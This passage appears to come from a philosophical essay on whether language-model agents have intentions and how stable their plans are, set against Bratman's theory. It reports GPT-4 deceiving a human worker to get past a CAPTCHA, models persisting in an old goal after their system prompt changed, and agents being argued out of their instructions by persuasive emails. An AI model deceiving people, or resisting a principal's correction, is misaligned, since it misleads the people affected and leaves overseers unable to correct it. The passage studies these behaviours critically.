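The first doubt is not very strong, since a battalion commander also gets his objectives from other people and makes plans to achieve them. The second limits how long an agent's intentions could last, but an agent that forgets everything at midnight could still intend to do something this afternoon. The third is more serious, because an agent that takes up whatever pattern of conduct it finds in its context may have no settled purpose. GPT-5.1's resistance to inherited drift suggests that models differ in how readily they do this.

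*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) allows that models may have something like intentions in a limited sense. In a safety test, GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was one, and then gave a deceptive reply. Nobody had specified deception as a means, though a person had set the goal it served.

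*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that large language models have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this doesn't show that the model does anything intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention for AI systems, but the definition assumes that a system acts robustly well on a model of what causes what, and it is unclear how far language models do.

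In episode 26 of the *AITEC Philosophy Podcast*, the philosopher Iwan Williams suggests that there may be no clear yes or no answer, because intentions have several features, including directing action, planning and commitment, and a system may have only some of them or have them only to a degree. This view fits the experiments well. It also leaves open whether incoherent plans are a failure of rationality in an agent or only a defect in a product, a question that matters to Bratman.

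### Bratman's conjecture about machines

Bratman conjectured in 1992 that a designer could reasonably give a machine stricter habits of not reconsidering its plans than he would recommend to reflective people. He reasoned that the designer considers consequences only once, when choosing the habit, and doesn't also have to justify each action. The designer might even build a machine that would drink Kavka's toxin, if machines with that disposition did better overall.

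Unlike a Tileworld robot, which can't question its program, a language model can reason about instructions in its context. Suppose a developer, to save calls to the model, tells a coding agent to finish each plan before considering another. Halfway through a plan, the agent finds existing software that would do the rest of the work in one step. The model can work out that the rule exists to save calls and that following it here will waste them. This is Smart's objection to rule-worship, and someone who wants the rule broken could make the same argument in an email to the agent. While designing their experiments, Arike and colleagues found that appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty caused more drift than blunt demands for a change.

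So the conjecture holds best when the designer puts the stability in code. Arguments can't change Arjmandi's plan store, which binds the model rather like Ulysses at the mast, and a designer could judge the store entirely by its results. When the designer puts the stability in words, the instruction works only as long as the model continues to follow it. This is a problem even if the model is not a reflective agent in Bratman's full sense, as long as its reasoning about the rule affects what it does. Nor does the model need much insight into itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes notice concepts that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, but a model can criticise a written rule without that ability, since it only has to read the rule.

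A reflective model might still have reason to accept a stricter rule than Nora should. Bratman makes an exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement, and it would also cover a model whose developers know that misleading messages or a bad history tend to distort its choices. In those conditions, the fact that a case seems like an obvious exception is weak evidence that it is one. But this doesn't justify ignoring the software that would finish the job in one step when nothing suggests that the model has misjudged it.

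### Giving way to correction

Even a very stable plan should yield to a correction from the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The plan matters because it serves what the principal wants done. If Nora tells the agent not to book the hotel after all, the effort it has put into the search is no reason to continue. The principal may also have discovered a mistake that the agent can't see, and the agent's confidence in its plan may result from that mistake.

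Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders, and a user might sensibly ask an agent for similar help resisting a temptation. But if an agent generally resisted later instructions, nobody could correct the earlier ones. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. They add that agents' difficulty in keeping a goal over long periods currently limits the danger from deception and manipulation.

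One of their experiments shows how persistence can prevent a legitimate change of goal. After the models had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The version of Claude that reasoned at length before acting usually switched. The researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change, so the models that failed to switch may not have noticed it. The experiment therefore tests only indirectly whether they would obey an explicit correction.

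An agent must also distinguish its principal's instructions from other people's attempts to influence it. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on this test but drifted badly from its goal in others. A model that follows instructions from the right source may therefore still fail to keep to its goal.

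Stopping at once may not be enough either. If someone had interrupted the agent that was waiting for Alex Turner, the account would still have had the wrong name. An agent that accepts a correction may need a new plan to undo what it has already done.
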